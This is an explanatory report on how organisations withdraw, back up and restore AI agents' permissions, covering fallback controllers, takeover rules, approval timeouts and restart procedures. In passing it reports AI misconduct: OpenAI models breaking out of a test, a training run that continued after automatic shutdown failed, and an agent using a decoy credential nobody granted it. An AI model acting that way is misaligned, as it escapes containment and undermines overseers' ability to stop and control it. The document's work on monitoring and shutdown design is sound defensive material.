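At 50 records a second, restoring 5,000 records takes 100 seconds. The recovery program may crash too, so each compensating step has to give the same result if it runs twice. For example, it should set a quantity to 40 rather than add 40, because repeating the addition would make the total too high. Before restoring a record, the program also has to check whether it has changed in the meantime. If a worker has taken six boxes and recorded this in the new database, restoring the old quantity of 40 would erase the correct figure of 34. The program can't fully undo some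 steps, such as sending an email or placing an order that the supplier may charge to cancel.

The recovery program needs a record of what the agent did, so the officer shouldn't delete the agent when withdrawing its permissions. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the services company Concentrix advises companies to deactivate an agent without fully removing it and to archive its prompts and other material. He also recommends mapping which people and systems depend on the agent before switching it off. His advice concerns planned retirement, but companies need to make this map before an emergency because they won't have time during one.

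The officer can also leave both agents running with read-only access. Their reports would help whoever takes over, but an agent that can only read can't get its task out of a dangerous condition. Read-only access is also the wrong choice if the officer suspects that an agent is leaking data or that its reports are false.

An agent needs permission to act in order to leave a dangerous condition. A reserve permission is a narrow grant that the issuer creates in advance and that becomes usable only when the main permission ends.

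| | Migration | Cold room |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The recovery program | A small control program in the cold room |
| Allowed | Restore the records listed in the log | Switch the cooling on and the thermostat to 5°C |
| Forbidden | Everything else, including deletions | Everything else, including switching the cooling off |
| Ends | When the old database is complete, or after 30 minutes | When the thermostat is in control, or after 30 minutes |

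The agent would be the most convenient holder because it knows the state of the task. But if the officer withdrew the agent's permission because it was malfunctioning, a separate program should do the work. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a similar limit on actions. Its example agent, which diagnoses faults in the power systems of driverless service vehicles, can recommend repairs freely but can carry out only pre-approved actions that reduce risk and downtime.

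A reserve permission must survive the withdrawal that activates it, so the officer has to grant it separately from the main permission, with its own epoch number. The gateway also needs a signed copy in case the issuer is down. Somebody may need to withdraw the reserve permission as well, so the officer should have two commands. One ends the agent's permission and makes the task safe, and the other also ends the reserve permission.

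### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have long used a simple controller as the backup for a complex one. In the Simplex design, a high-performance controller does the work without a guarantee of safety, a simple and safe controller can handle dangerous situations, and a monitor decides which of them is in charge (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. *GURU* (2026) traces the design to a 2001 paper by Sha and mentions later uses in flight control and spacecraft.

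Simplex is also a way of granting and withdrawing permission. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it lets the complex controller act only while the conditions that make its actions safe continue to hold, rather than trying to prove that the controller itself is safe. When those conditions no longer hold, another controller is ready to take over.

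In the cold room, the agent is the complex controller and the thermostat is the simple one. Suppose the monitor reads the temperature once a minute, and the cooling takes five minutes to have any effect. The room could warm for six minutes after a reading, so the monitor has to switch to the thermostat at

`8 − 0.2 × (1 + 5) = 6.8°C`

A normal ten-minute defrost ends at 6°C and doesn't trigger the switch. If the monitor switched only at 7.5°C, the room would reach at least 8.5°C even with a perfect thermostat. The monitor must therefore switch well before the limit, while the simple controller can still recover.

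This calculation needs a danger that the monitor can measure, a known worst rate of change, and a simple controller that works from every condition in which it may take over. Many agent tasks lack all of these. For example, no instrument can detect that a migrated record describes the wrong product, and no simple program can decide how to correct it. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that language-model agents fail through faulty reasoning and departures from protocol, not through hardware faults or explicit logic errors. It describes adapting Simplex to them as an open question.

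Partial versions of the Simplex design give weaker guarantees. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) checks the changes that agents propose to cloud systems before they take effect. Its assurance is probabilistic because it has to assess whether a single change makes sense, rather than compare a continuous process with formal limits as safety monitors usually do. *ADMITBench* (2026) treats a language model's advice on industrial plants as untrusted and has an independent program evaluate each proposed action, but it explicitly does not claim the formal guarantees of a verified Simplex system.

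Simplex fits better where a trusted older method can do the job. In *GURU*, learned agents do the high-performance work, validated solvers and collision-avoidance algorithms serve as the fallback, and a rules engine chooses between them. For restocking, the warehouse could fall back on the fixed rule it probably used before it had an agent, such as ordering 20 cases from the usual supplier whenever stock fell below ten. The rule ignores prices and seasons but keeps the shelves full. A second copy of the agent would be a poor fallback because it would have the same software faults. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the established defence against shared faults is a backup of a different design.

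Even a successful switch to a fallback may leave the work undone. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that Simplex-style methods for vehicles mainly prevent collisions and similar dangers, and proposes also checking whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. Similarly, a warehouse fallback that refused every purchase order would protect the budget but let stock run out.

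### How a car hands control to its driver

Some tasks have no adequate simple controller, so a person has to take over. Automated driving has the most detailed rules for this. Engineers in that field define a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. This is the car's safe state, although a car stopped on a motorway is still at risk, just less so than a moving car that nobody is driving.

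*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which control steering and speed at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The original version took effect in January 2021. The regulation calls a request for the driver to take over a "transition demand".

1. While driving, the system checks that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. For availability, it needs at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds.
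2. If the system detects a failure or an unexpected event that it can't handle, it issues a transition demand immediately. Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop first if the driver doesn't respond.
3. The system keeps driving and closes anything else the driver was doing on the car's displays. It makes the warning stronger within four seconds.
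4. The driver takes over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Holding the wheel in response to the demand is enough only if the system confirms that the driver is attentive.
5. If the driver doesn't take over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started. After a severe failure, it may begin at once.
6. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The system then switches off, and the driver can't reactivate it until the engine has been restarted.

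The car must therefore normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts braking to a stop. At 130 km/h it travels about 361 metres in that time and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so the demand for a motorway exit has to come at least 524 metres before the exit.

### How long people take to take over

Most drivers need less than ten seconds to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, reports an analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature. The studies' mean times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four car manufacturers reported 1,143 cases, and each manufacturer's mean was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. The review concludes that researchers haven't agreed on one takeover time that fits every situation.

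Average response times also don't show how slow some drivers are. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, drivers took 3.98 seconds on average to make their first active input, but the slowest took 16.3 seconds. By then, a car could have been braking for six seconds.

People also need time to regain control after they first respond. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured how long drivers took to press a takeover button and how long they then took to regain control. They pressed the button after 3.12 seconds on average, and always within 5.55 seconds. Regaining control took another 3.89 seconds on average, but up to 21.2 seconds. A system that measured only the button press would have counted the slowest driver as ready about 20 seconds too early.

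If a takeover request comes too late, even a quick driver can't respond in time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars drifted out of their lanes about half a second after requesting a takeover, which is about a fifth of the 2.72-second average.

### What carries over to software agents

| In the car | At the warehouse |
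|---|---|
| The system checks that the driver is available | The agent's software checks that somebody is on duty before starting a migration |
| The car keeps driving while it requests a takeover | The agent finishes its current step, if the officer still trusts it |
| The warning becomes stronger | The request goes to more people |
| The driver must be in control before the system lets go | The officer must accept the list of open tasks, not just dismiss an alert |
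| The car stops if nobody responds | A recovery program brings the task to its own safe state |

Drivers' takeover times don't apply to an officer who supervises agents. A driver is already in the seat and can see the road, whereas the officer may be asleep and will have to find out which 5,000 records have moved. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* concludes that other activities generally slow takeovers, and the officer is nearly always doing something else. The September 2026 stop at OpenAI took more than two hours, even with a reviewer already at work.

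Every car can use a standstill as its safe state, but no single safe state works for every agent. Whoever designs the task therefore has to define a safe state for each stage and test how the agent reaches it.

A car can usually drive for another ten seconds, but an agent that loses its permissions because it is malfunctioning shouldn't keep working while it waits for the officer. Its case resembles a severe failure, for which the regulation lets the car act immediately. Waiting for a person is worthwhile only if the automatic response could do harm, as stopping on a motorway could. Restarting the cooling does no harm, so the cold-room program should do it at once and inform the officer afterwards.

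### When nobody answers a request for approval

Suppose the restocking agent, which has a $500 limit, requests approval at 4:50 p.m. on Friday for a $1,200 order of hospital gloves. The officer has gone home, and the gloves will run out on Sunday.

The request could expire after four hours, so that the officer can't approve it on Monday, when the price may have changed or somebody may have bought gloves by phone. But the shortage can then disappear from everyone's screen while the shelf is still emptying. Expiry should therefore cancel the proposed order and leave the shortage on the list of open problems.

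Escalation sends the request to somebody else if the first person doesn't answer. If each of three people has a 70% chance of answering within ten minutes, and their chances are independent, the chance of an answer within half an hour is

`1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%`

All three recipients may be unavailable at once, for example because they are at the same company dinner. The later recipients may also know less about gloves and approve whatever the agent proposes. Contacting all three at once would save up to 20 minutes, but it interrupts more people, and two of them may give opposite answers. The issuer then has to record one decision and ignore the rest.

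Appointing a deputy avoids some of these problems. The officer could authorise a colleague to approve orders of up to $2,000 from Friday evening until 8 a.m. on Monday. The deputy expects the call and knows what to check. But the deputy may also fail to answer, and each deputy adds another account that can approve spending. A deputy's authority can also outlast the officer's absence, so it should expire automatically on Monday.

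With refusal by default, an unanswered request counts as a no. The main argument for this rule is that a malfunctioning agent can't gain permissions by making requests at night, when nobody answers. The argument against it is the coverage gap, since the hospital may run out of gloves even though nobody decided to let that happen.

The car responds to silence by neither driving on nor switching off where it is, which suggests a compromise for the agent. It could use its existing permission to place one $500 order, enough to last until Tuesday, while the rest waits for approval. The permission checker must allow only one such order per refused request. Otherwise the agent could avoid approval by splitting the $1,200 into three small orders.

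Emergency access is for cases that the other arrangements miss. The night manager takes a temporary permission without anyone's approval and gives a reason. The system alerts the officer, records every action and ends the permission after an hour. On Monday, somebody other than the manager reviews what was done. This can prevent serious harm when every approver is away. But the review comes after the money has gone, and if people use emergency access every week, it becomes an ordinary permission with weaker checks. Emergency access also has to work while the issuer is down, which makes it hard to withdraw.

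The agent shouldn't be able to open emergency access itself, because later review doesn't pressure a program to be careful the way it does a manager who will have to explain a purchase.

For the gloves, the warehouse could combine these arrangements:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday, 4:50 p.m. | The agent requests approval from the officer |
| 5:00 p.m. | The request goes to the deputy |
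| 5:20 p.m. | Nobody has answered, so the agent places one $500 order |
| 8:50 p.m. | The original request expires, but the shortage stays on the list |
| Saturday | If the supplier can't deliver the small order, the night manager can use emergency access |

### Withdrawing permission from a legitimate agent

These arrangements also matter when the withdrawal was a mistake. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, reports a laboratory test with a fake credential that triggers an alarm when anyone uses it. The alarm relies on the assumption that legitimate users have no reason to touch the credential. In one run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used the fake one instead, and the gateway revoked its access.

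Whether this withdrawal was wrongful is debatable. The agent was working for a legitimate user but, like PocketOS's agent, it used a credential nobody had granted it. The alarm correctly detected this behaviour but wrongly suggested that an attacker was responsible. The result comes from a single run with a small model, so it shows that such a mistake can happen but not how often.

Ghifiardi recommends treating this kind of alarm as strong but inconclusive evidence and choosing a narrow, reversible response, such as revoking one agent's permissions for 15 minutes. A rough calculation supports keeping revocations short. Suppose that over 1,000 days a monitor revokes the restocking agent's permissions ten times by mistake and once correctly, and that the correct revocation saves $3,000. If each mistaken revocation lasts 15 minutes and costs $20, the monitor saves $2,800 overall. If each lasts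 a weekend and costs $500 in lost sales, the monitor loses $2,000, even though its accuracy is the same.

A block that ends by itself has the opposite weakness, because a malfunctioning agent gets its permission back if nobody investigates within 15 minutes. The warehouse could use short blocks for orders, where the $3,000 limit still applies, and require a person to decide whether to restore permission for anything more dangerous.

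### Backup processes at US banks

Several large and mid-sized US banks have tightened control of their own AI agents since OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). One source told Reuters that banks are limiting how long agents can keep working and planning how to continue operations if they have to shut an agent down.

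Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, which carries the Reuters report, adds that banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. This also comes from one source. Four sources said banks are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent and identify any processes it had created. The report names no bank testing backups and gives no results, so it is evidence that banks take the disruption a shutdown would cause seriously, but it doesn't show that their backups work.

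The three functions need different backups. Loan applications can usually wait a day, but fraud detection can't, because without it the bank has to either let payments through unchecked or hold them all. Reviews of possible financial crime can wait for a while, but the backlog grows. If an agent handled 2,000 reviews a day and a trained employee could handle 40, the bank would need 50 employees to keep up. A realistic test would therefore run the backup at full load for long enough to show which cases the bank has to postpone and whether the staff still know how to do the work.

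Cyprus Mail's *Banking regulators step up scrutiny of AI risks* (2026) reports that US regulators want to know how banks can shut down autonomous systems and whether people remain involved in key decisions. The regulators are still gathering information and haven't yet told banks what to do. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

### What the EU AI Act requires

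The EU AI Act addresses stopping only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that allows the system "to come to a halt in a safe state". The overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article doesn't define a safe state.

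A switch that only cuts off the model may therefore not be enough for a high-risk agent. If the cold-room agent were high-risk, a stop button that left the cooling off would hardly meet the requirement. The provider would have to build in a way to reach a safe state, or specify measures for the company using the agent to take.

The rule on backup plans is weaker. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and requires technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Robustness "may be achieved" through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup plan is one way to meet the duty but isn't required of every provider. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions more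 generally.

Neither duty applies yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments now in force postponed the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and access to essential services among these uses, and gives 2 August 2028 as the date when the obligations start for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products.

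An agent that orders paper probably won't fall into either group. An agent that assesses people's creditworthiness for loans in the EU probably will, but the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from that category. A bank could therefore have a legal duty to stop its loan agent in a safe state but no equivalent duty under these articles for its fraud agent, even though interrupting fraud detection would probably do harm sooner.

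## When can permissions be restored after a failure?

Backup processes keep work going while an agent is stopped. Once the failed component is running again, the purchasing officer has to decide when to restore the agent's permissions. A working connection isn't enough to justify restoring them, because the agent may not have the result of its last action before the failure.

### One order or two

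Suppose the restocking agent sends a supplier a $400 order for paper and the connection breaks before a reply arrives. The agent's last saved note on the order is "awaiting confirmation". When the connection returns, the agent could send the order again without checking on the first one, which engineers call a blind retry. If the supplier had already accepted the first order, the warehouse would spend $800 instead of $400.

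*The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes a similar hypothetical case at a hospital. While the purchasing agent is cut off, an employee phones the supplier and learns that the boxes are already on a truck. Unless the employee records the call where the agent's software can find it, the agent's task remains unfinished and it may buy the boxes a second time.

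One remedy is a status query, in which the agent looks the order up in the supplier's system before doing anything else. If the order is there, the agent records it and needs to do nothing more. If it isn't, the agent still can't be certain that the order failed, because its first request may be delayed in the network. If it sends a new order at that point, the supplier could receive both.

A request identifier also covers the delayed request:

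1. Before the first attempt, the agent's software creates a unique identifier and saves it with the full text of the order.
2. It sends both to the supplier.
3. The supplier's system looks for the identifier in its records. If it is new, the system stores it and books the order in one indivisible step.
4. If the identifier is already there, the system books nothing and returns the result of the first attempt.

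Only one copy can create an order, so it no longer matters which arrives first. Engineers call such a request idempotent because repeating it has no further effect.

To retry a request, the software around the language model should resend the saved text instead of having the model write a new request. The model might order "20 reams of A4" the first time and "four cases of copier paper" the second, with a new identifier, and the supplier would treat these as two orders.

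Eurasia Review points out that identifiers work only with a suitable retention period and a current authorization check. If the supplier deletes identifiers after 24 hours and the outage lasts 30 hours, the supplier treats a retry as a new order. The agent should then check the order's status, and involve a person if the answer is unclear. The officer may also have withdrawn permission in the meantime. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a queued message that is no longer valid because an approval was withdrawn or a contact changed. The agent therefore needs permission when it sends the retry, even though it had permission for the original order.

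### When the supplier offers neither

A small supplier that takes orders by email may have no identifiers and no way to check an order's status. The agent should leave the order alone and keep the $400 reserved in its budget while a person looks for evidence of the order, such as an invoice, a shipping notice or a charge to the company's account. A phone call may settle the question, especially if the supplier agrees in writing to cancel any duplicate.

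If nobody can reach the supplier, somebody has to decide under uncertainty. Let q be the chance that the first order went through, D the cost of a duplicate and S the cost of going without the goods. Ordering again makes sense when

`(1 − q) × S > q × D`

Suppose q is 80% and D, the cost of returning a duplicate, is $60. If running out of printer paper costs $20, the expected loss is $4 from waiting and $48 from ordering again, so the officer should wait. If the order was for hospital gloves and a shortage would cost $5,000, the expected loss from waiting is $1,000, so the officer should order again. A smaller second order, enough for two days, would reduce D. The estimate of q should fall over time if the supplier normally ships within a day and nothing has arrived.

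The second order needs its own $400 reservation because the warehouse may have to pay for both. For an irreversible effect, such as a payment to an outside account, D may be so large that waiting for proof is the only sensible choice.

### The order in which permissions return

A two-second network fault requires only a status query or a retry with the same identifier. After a longer outage, or any outage during which the agent or its permission system may have changed, the officer should restore permissions in steps.

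The officer first reconciles the records by comparing the agent's list of orders with those of the permission checker and the suppliers, and adds anything employees bought by phone. The officer also enters any withdrawals that the issuer couldn't record while it was down. Otherwise the system would restore permissions that somebody had already decided to withdraw.

Next, the officer tests the checks and the logs by sending the harmless test order that the checker always denies, then confirming that the gateway refused it and that the refusal appears in the log. To test revocation, the officer issues a permission to a test program, withdraws it and measures how long the gateway keeps accepting it. This test has to come before the agent restarts, because the officer would use revocation to stop the agent if the restart went badly.

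The issuer creates new permissions only after that. It does not revive the old ones, although that would be quicker, because they reflect budgets and approvals from before the failure. If the agent had a $3,000 budget, has spent $1,600 and has one $400 order unresolved, the new grant should allow $1,000. The issuer also revokes the old refresh tokens and raises the epoch number, so that suppliers with a fence reject any old order that arrives late.

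The new permissions start narrow and widen in stages.

| Stage | What the agent may do | When the officer moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Read stock levels and draft orders for a person to check | The drafts take account of everything already on its way |
| Limited writing | Place one order at a time, up to $100, with one supplier | Each order appears exactly once in the supplier's records |
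| Full use | Everything in the new grant | The grant ends or the officer withdraws it |

The reading stage can reveal a bad reconciliation before the agent spends any money. If the agent drafts another order for the $400 of paper, its records are still wrong.

The limited stage finds frequent faults better than rare ones. If n orders go through without an error, and errors are independent, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. After thirty error-free orders, which take five days at six orders a day, the error rate could therefore still be as high as about 10%. A company can't rule out rare faults this way, so the final grant still needs limits that keep the harm from a rare fault tolerable.

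Each stage of restoring permissions also extends the time during which the agent can't do all its work. Permissions for essential purchases should go through the stages first, and the backup process should keep running until the agent is back in full use.

Eurasia Review proposes a test that a company could run before buying an agent. The vendor simulates an order that the supplier accepts without sending a confirmation, an employee verifies the order through another channel, and the vendor then restores the connection. The agent passes if the next shift can establish what happened and exactly one authorised purchase results. The buyer should also confirm that it can stop the agent from spending while still letting it read and prepare drafts.

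### Why simultaneous renewals can bring the issuer down again

New permissions come from the issuer, which may have just restarted. Suppose a company has 6,000 agents with tokens that last five minutes. Renewals are normally spread out at about 20 a second, and the issuer can handle 100 a second. After a ten-minute outage, every token has expired, so all 6,000 agents request a new one as soon as the issuer returns.

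If each agent waits ten seconds for a reply before sending another request, the issuer serves 1,000 agents before the other 5,000 try again. Their first requests are still in the queue, and the issuer handles requests in order, so it spends the next 50 seconds on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. Meanwhile, the agents add 5,000 new requests every ten seconds. The issuer is fully busy, yet none of the remaining agents gets a token. If the queue fills the issuer's memory, the issuer crashes again.

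Random delays prevent the pile-up. If each agent picks a random moment within two minutes for its first request, the average rate is

`6,000 / 120 = 50 requests per second`

Spreading agents' token requests randomly over two minutes keeps the load at half of what the issuer can handle. If every agent waited exactly two minutes, the requests would still arrive together. Random delays also stagger the tokens' expiry times, so they don't all expire at once later. An agent whose request fails should retry with randomised exponential backoff, which Google's copies of Service Control lacked in June 2025, and the issuer should drop requests whose senders have given up.

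The drawback is that an agent waits a minute on average and two at most. The company can give a shorter window to the few agents that can't wait that long.

A similar overload spread the Microsoft outage of November 2026, but redirected traffic caused it rather than expired tokens. According to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026), Microsoft's traffic system sent requests from unresponsive servers to healthy ones, which normally helps but this time made the failure worse.

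### Microsoft's recovery and Hamilton's

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed around the world, along with the Microsoft 365 services that depend on it. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, until 16:10 UTC on 13 November. It quotes a Microsoft statement attributing the outage to "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI".

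The technical issue was a software defect that had been on Microsoft's gateway servers since July. It surfaced while about 14% of the servers were out of use, when traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat service, moved to a gateway that also served email. At the worst point, more than 80% of the affected servers didn't respond.

Even after engineers had a fix, they couldn't turn everything back on at once. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) lists five steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it, apply the patch, restart it again and return it to use. Engineers patched the servers in groups, and Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November, 12 hours after the main outage ended.

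Exchange Online also extended the time it keeps trying to deliver a message from 24 to 48 hours. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that all the queued messages eventually arrived. This is good for ordinary mail, but it complicates recovery for an agent that orders by email. Suppose the agent's order was queued on Thursday and an employee phoned in the same order on Friday. On Saturday, Microsoft's fully recovered service delivers the email, and the supplier ships the goods again.

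Hamilton City Council in New Zealand kept its online services closed after a Microsoft outage ended. Eurasia Review reports that on Friday, 13 November, residents could pay bills at the council's counter but not online, and couldn't submit certain applications. Life.ru's *Сбой Microsoft парализовал работу госучреждений Новой Зеландии* reports that the council had switched off online payments and building applications while serving people in person. Microsoft's main outage ended early on Saturday morning, New Zealand time. The council waited through the weekend and reopened its online services one by one after checks, and by Monday afternoon they were operating again.

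The council's customers therefore waited about two days longer than Microsoft's figures suggest. Eurasia Review doesn't describe the checks or report any faults they found, so we can't tell from this case whether the extra time prevented errors. The case is still an example of a customer deciding for itself when to reopen. Microsoft could tell that its servers were healthy, but not which of the council's payments were complete.

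Other customers needed different things before they could return to normal. Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended court deadlines for 12 and 13 November because lawyers couldn't reliably receive the emailed codes they needed to file documents. In England, NHS Supply Chain had delays to inbound orders, but its warehouses and transport kept working, and staff could telephone customers. Before returning to normal, a supplier in this position has to find out whether each order exists.

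The Brazilian case also implies that an email outage would lock the officer out of the page that withdraws permissions if logging in requires an emailed code. Eurasia Review warns that an agent, its override and its backup application may all depend on one identity service, even though they look like separate systems.

### How OpenAI restored its research work

OpenAI faced a harder version of Hamilton's decision after the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, because its own agents had caused the incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what the company did over the following weeks.

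OpenAI first paused all runs on its research computers in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Fairly quickly, it restored a more limited and secure way to execute code. It then examined each training, evaluation or processing job to determine whether it could safely resume. Some jobs resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

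The strictest controls applied to work with Astra, a forthcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, and to all other work related to hacking. On 18 August, OpenAI was still keeping many workloads paused until it could move them to the new environments. It moved safety and alignment work first. Its largest planned training run also stayed on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and the model's behaviour.

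OpenAI's sequence resembles the warehouse's in starting with limited functions and essential work and restoring full use last. But OpenAI widened access one job at a time, whereas the officer widens one agent's permissions. Judging each job separately takes longer than a general restart, but jobs that are ready don't have to wait for those that aren't, and a mistaken approval releases only one job.

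OpenAI says the higher standards caused great cost and delays to its research, and estimates that the expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI's own account doesn't say how many workloads were reviewed, refused or paused again. The careful restart didn't prevent the incident of 20 September, when an automatic shutdown failed and a training run continued for hours. Shutdown mechanisms, and the network restrictions they are meant to back up, therefore need to pass a test before each restart.

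### What US agencies recommend before a restart

In October 2026, the US federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) included such tests in their advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general because, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, an executive order tells federal agencies to use that term instead of "AI".

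The ten practices are voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA intend them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. An unauthorised payment can be a control incident even if no computer system has been broken into.

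Operators should prepare a policy that sets the response to defined scenarios, a system that enforces it automatically, and ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. According to The Vanguard USA, the practices include shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, unintended activity, and failed controls.

A monitor outage is easy to overlook because the agent keeps working. The permission checker still approves calls within the grant, but nothing checks those calls for harmful patterns, such as repeated orders at triple the usual price. Stopping the agent during the outage applies the fail-closed rule to monitoring, much as Control Room applies it to permission, but it also interrupts work for as long as the monitor is down. At the warehouse, the officer could stop only the orders and let stock readings continue.

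The seventh practice tells operators to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. The National Law Review summarises its steps:

- Rebuild the model, its software and its tool settings from verified copies, and patch or report any weakness that the agent exploited.
- Confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work.
- Verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions.
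- Record the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

Senior leadership should also be satisfied with the risk before work resumes. For the warehouse, a replay could send the mistaken order for twelve cases through the gateway with deliveries switched off. If the new rule blocks it, the repair works for that order, though the agent might make a different mistake next time. Revoking the credentials an agent accessed belongs to the earlier response stage, which fits the rule that a restarted agent should receive fresh permissions.

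### The missing identity records

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, criticizes the practices for taking the AI developer's perspective. The practices name four layers to monitor: the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network. The list omits the identity records, OAuth grants and API tokens that a deployed agent uses to act. Logs kept by the systems an agent calls also provide evidence from a source other than the agent.

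The same gap affects cleanup. The practices call for a developer to revoke credentials "under the organization's control". If a developer's agent has obtained a token for the warehouse's ordering system, the warehouse has to find and revoke it. The token would remain valid even if the developer stopped the agent.

The criticism holds for the list of monitoring layers, but NIST, NSA and CISA do address identity. They include credential management and least privilege in preparation, and ExecutiveGov notes that the document refers to a separate federal report on protecting identity tokens. The document's stated audience also explains much of its perspective. A company that only uses agents still has to add the missing records to its own restart plan.

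Saul (2026), who leads the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to security incidents, recommends cataloguing an AI system's API keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong. The officer can then see which credentials to replace and which other programs will stop working when the old ones are disabled. Otherwise, the officer may restart the agent with a new token while a forgotten one still works.

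The company must also keep its logs long enough to use them. According to TechRadar, many companies delete logs after 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach of its medical services portal, and Google took about four months to confirm one of its own incidents. With 90-day logs, a company in Australia's position would have had six days to copy the evidence. In the Google case, the logs from the day of the breach would already have been deleted, so nobody could have used them to establish which permissions were safe to restore.
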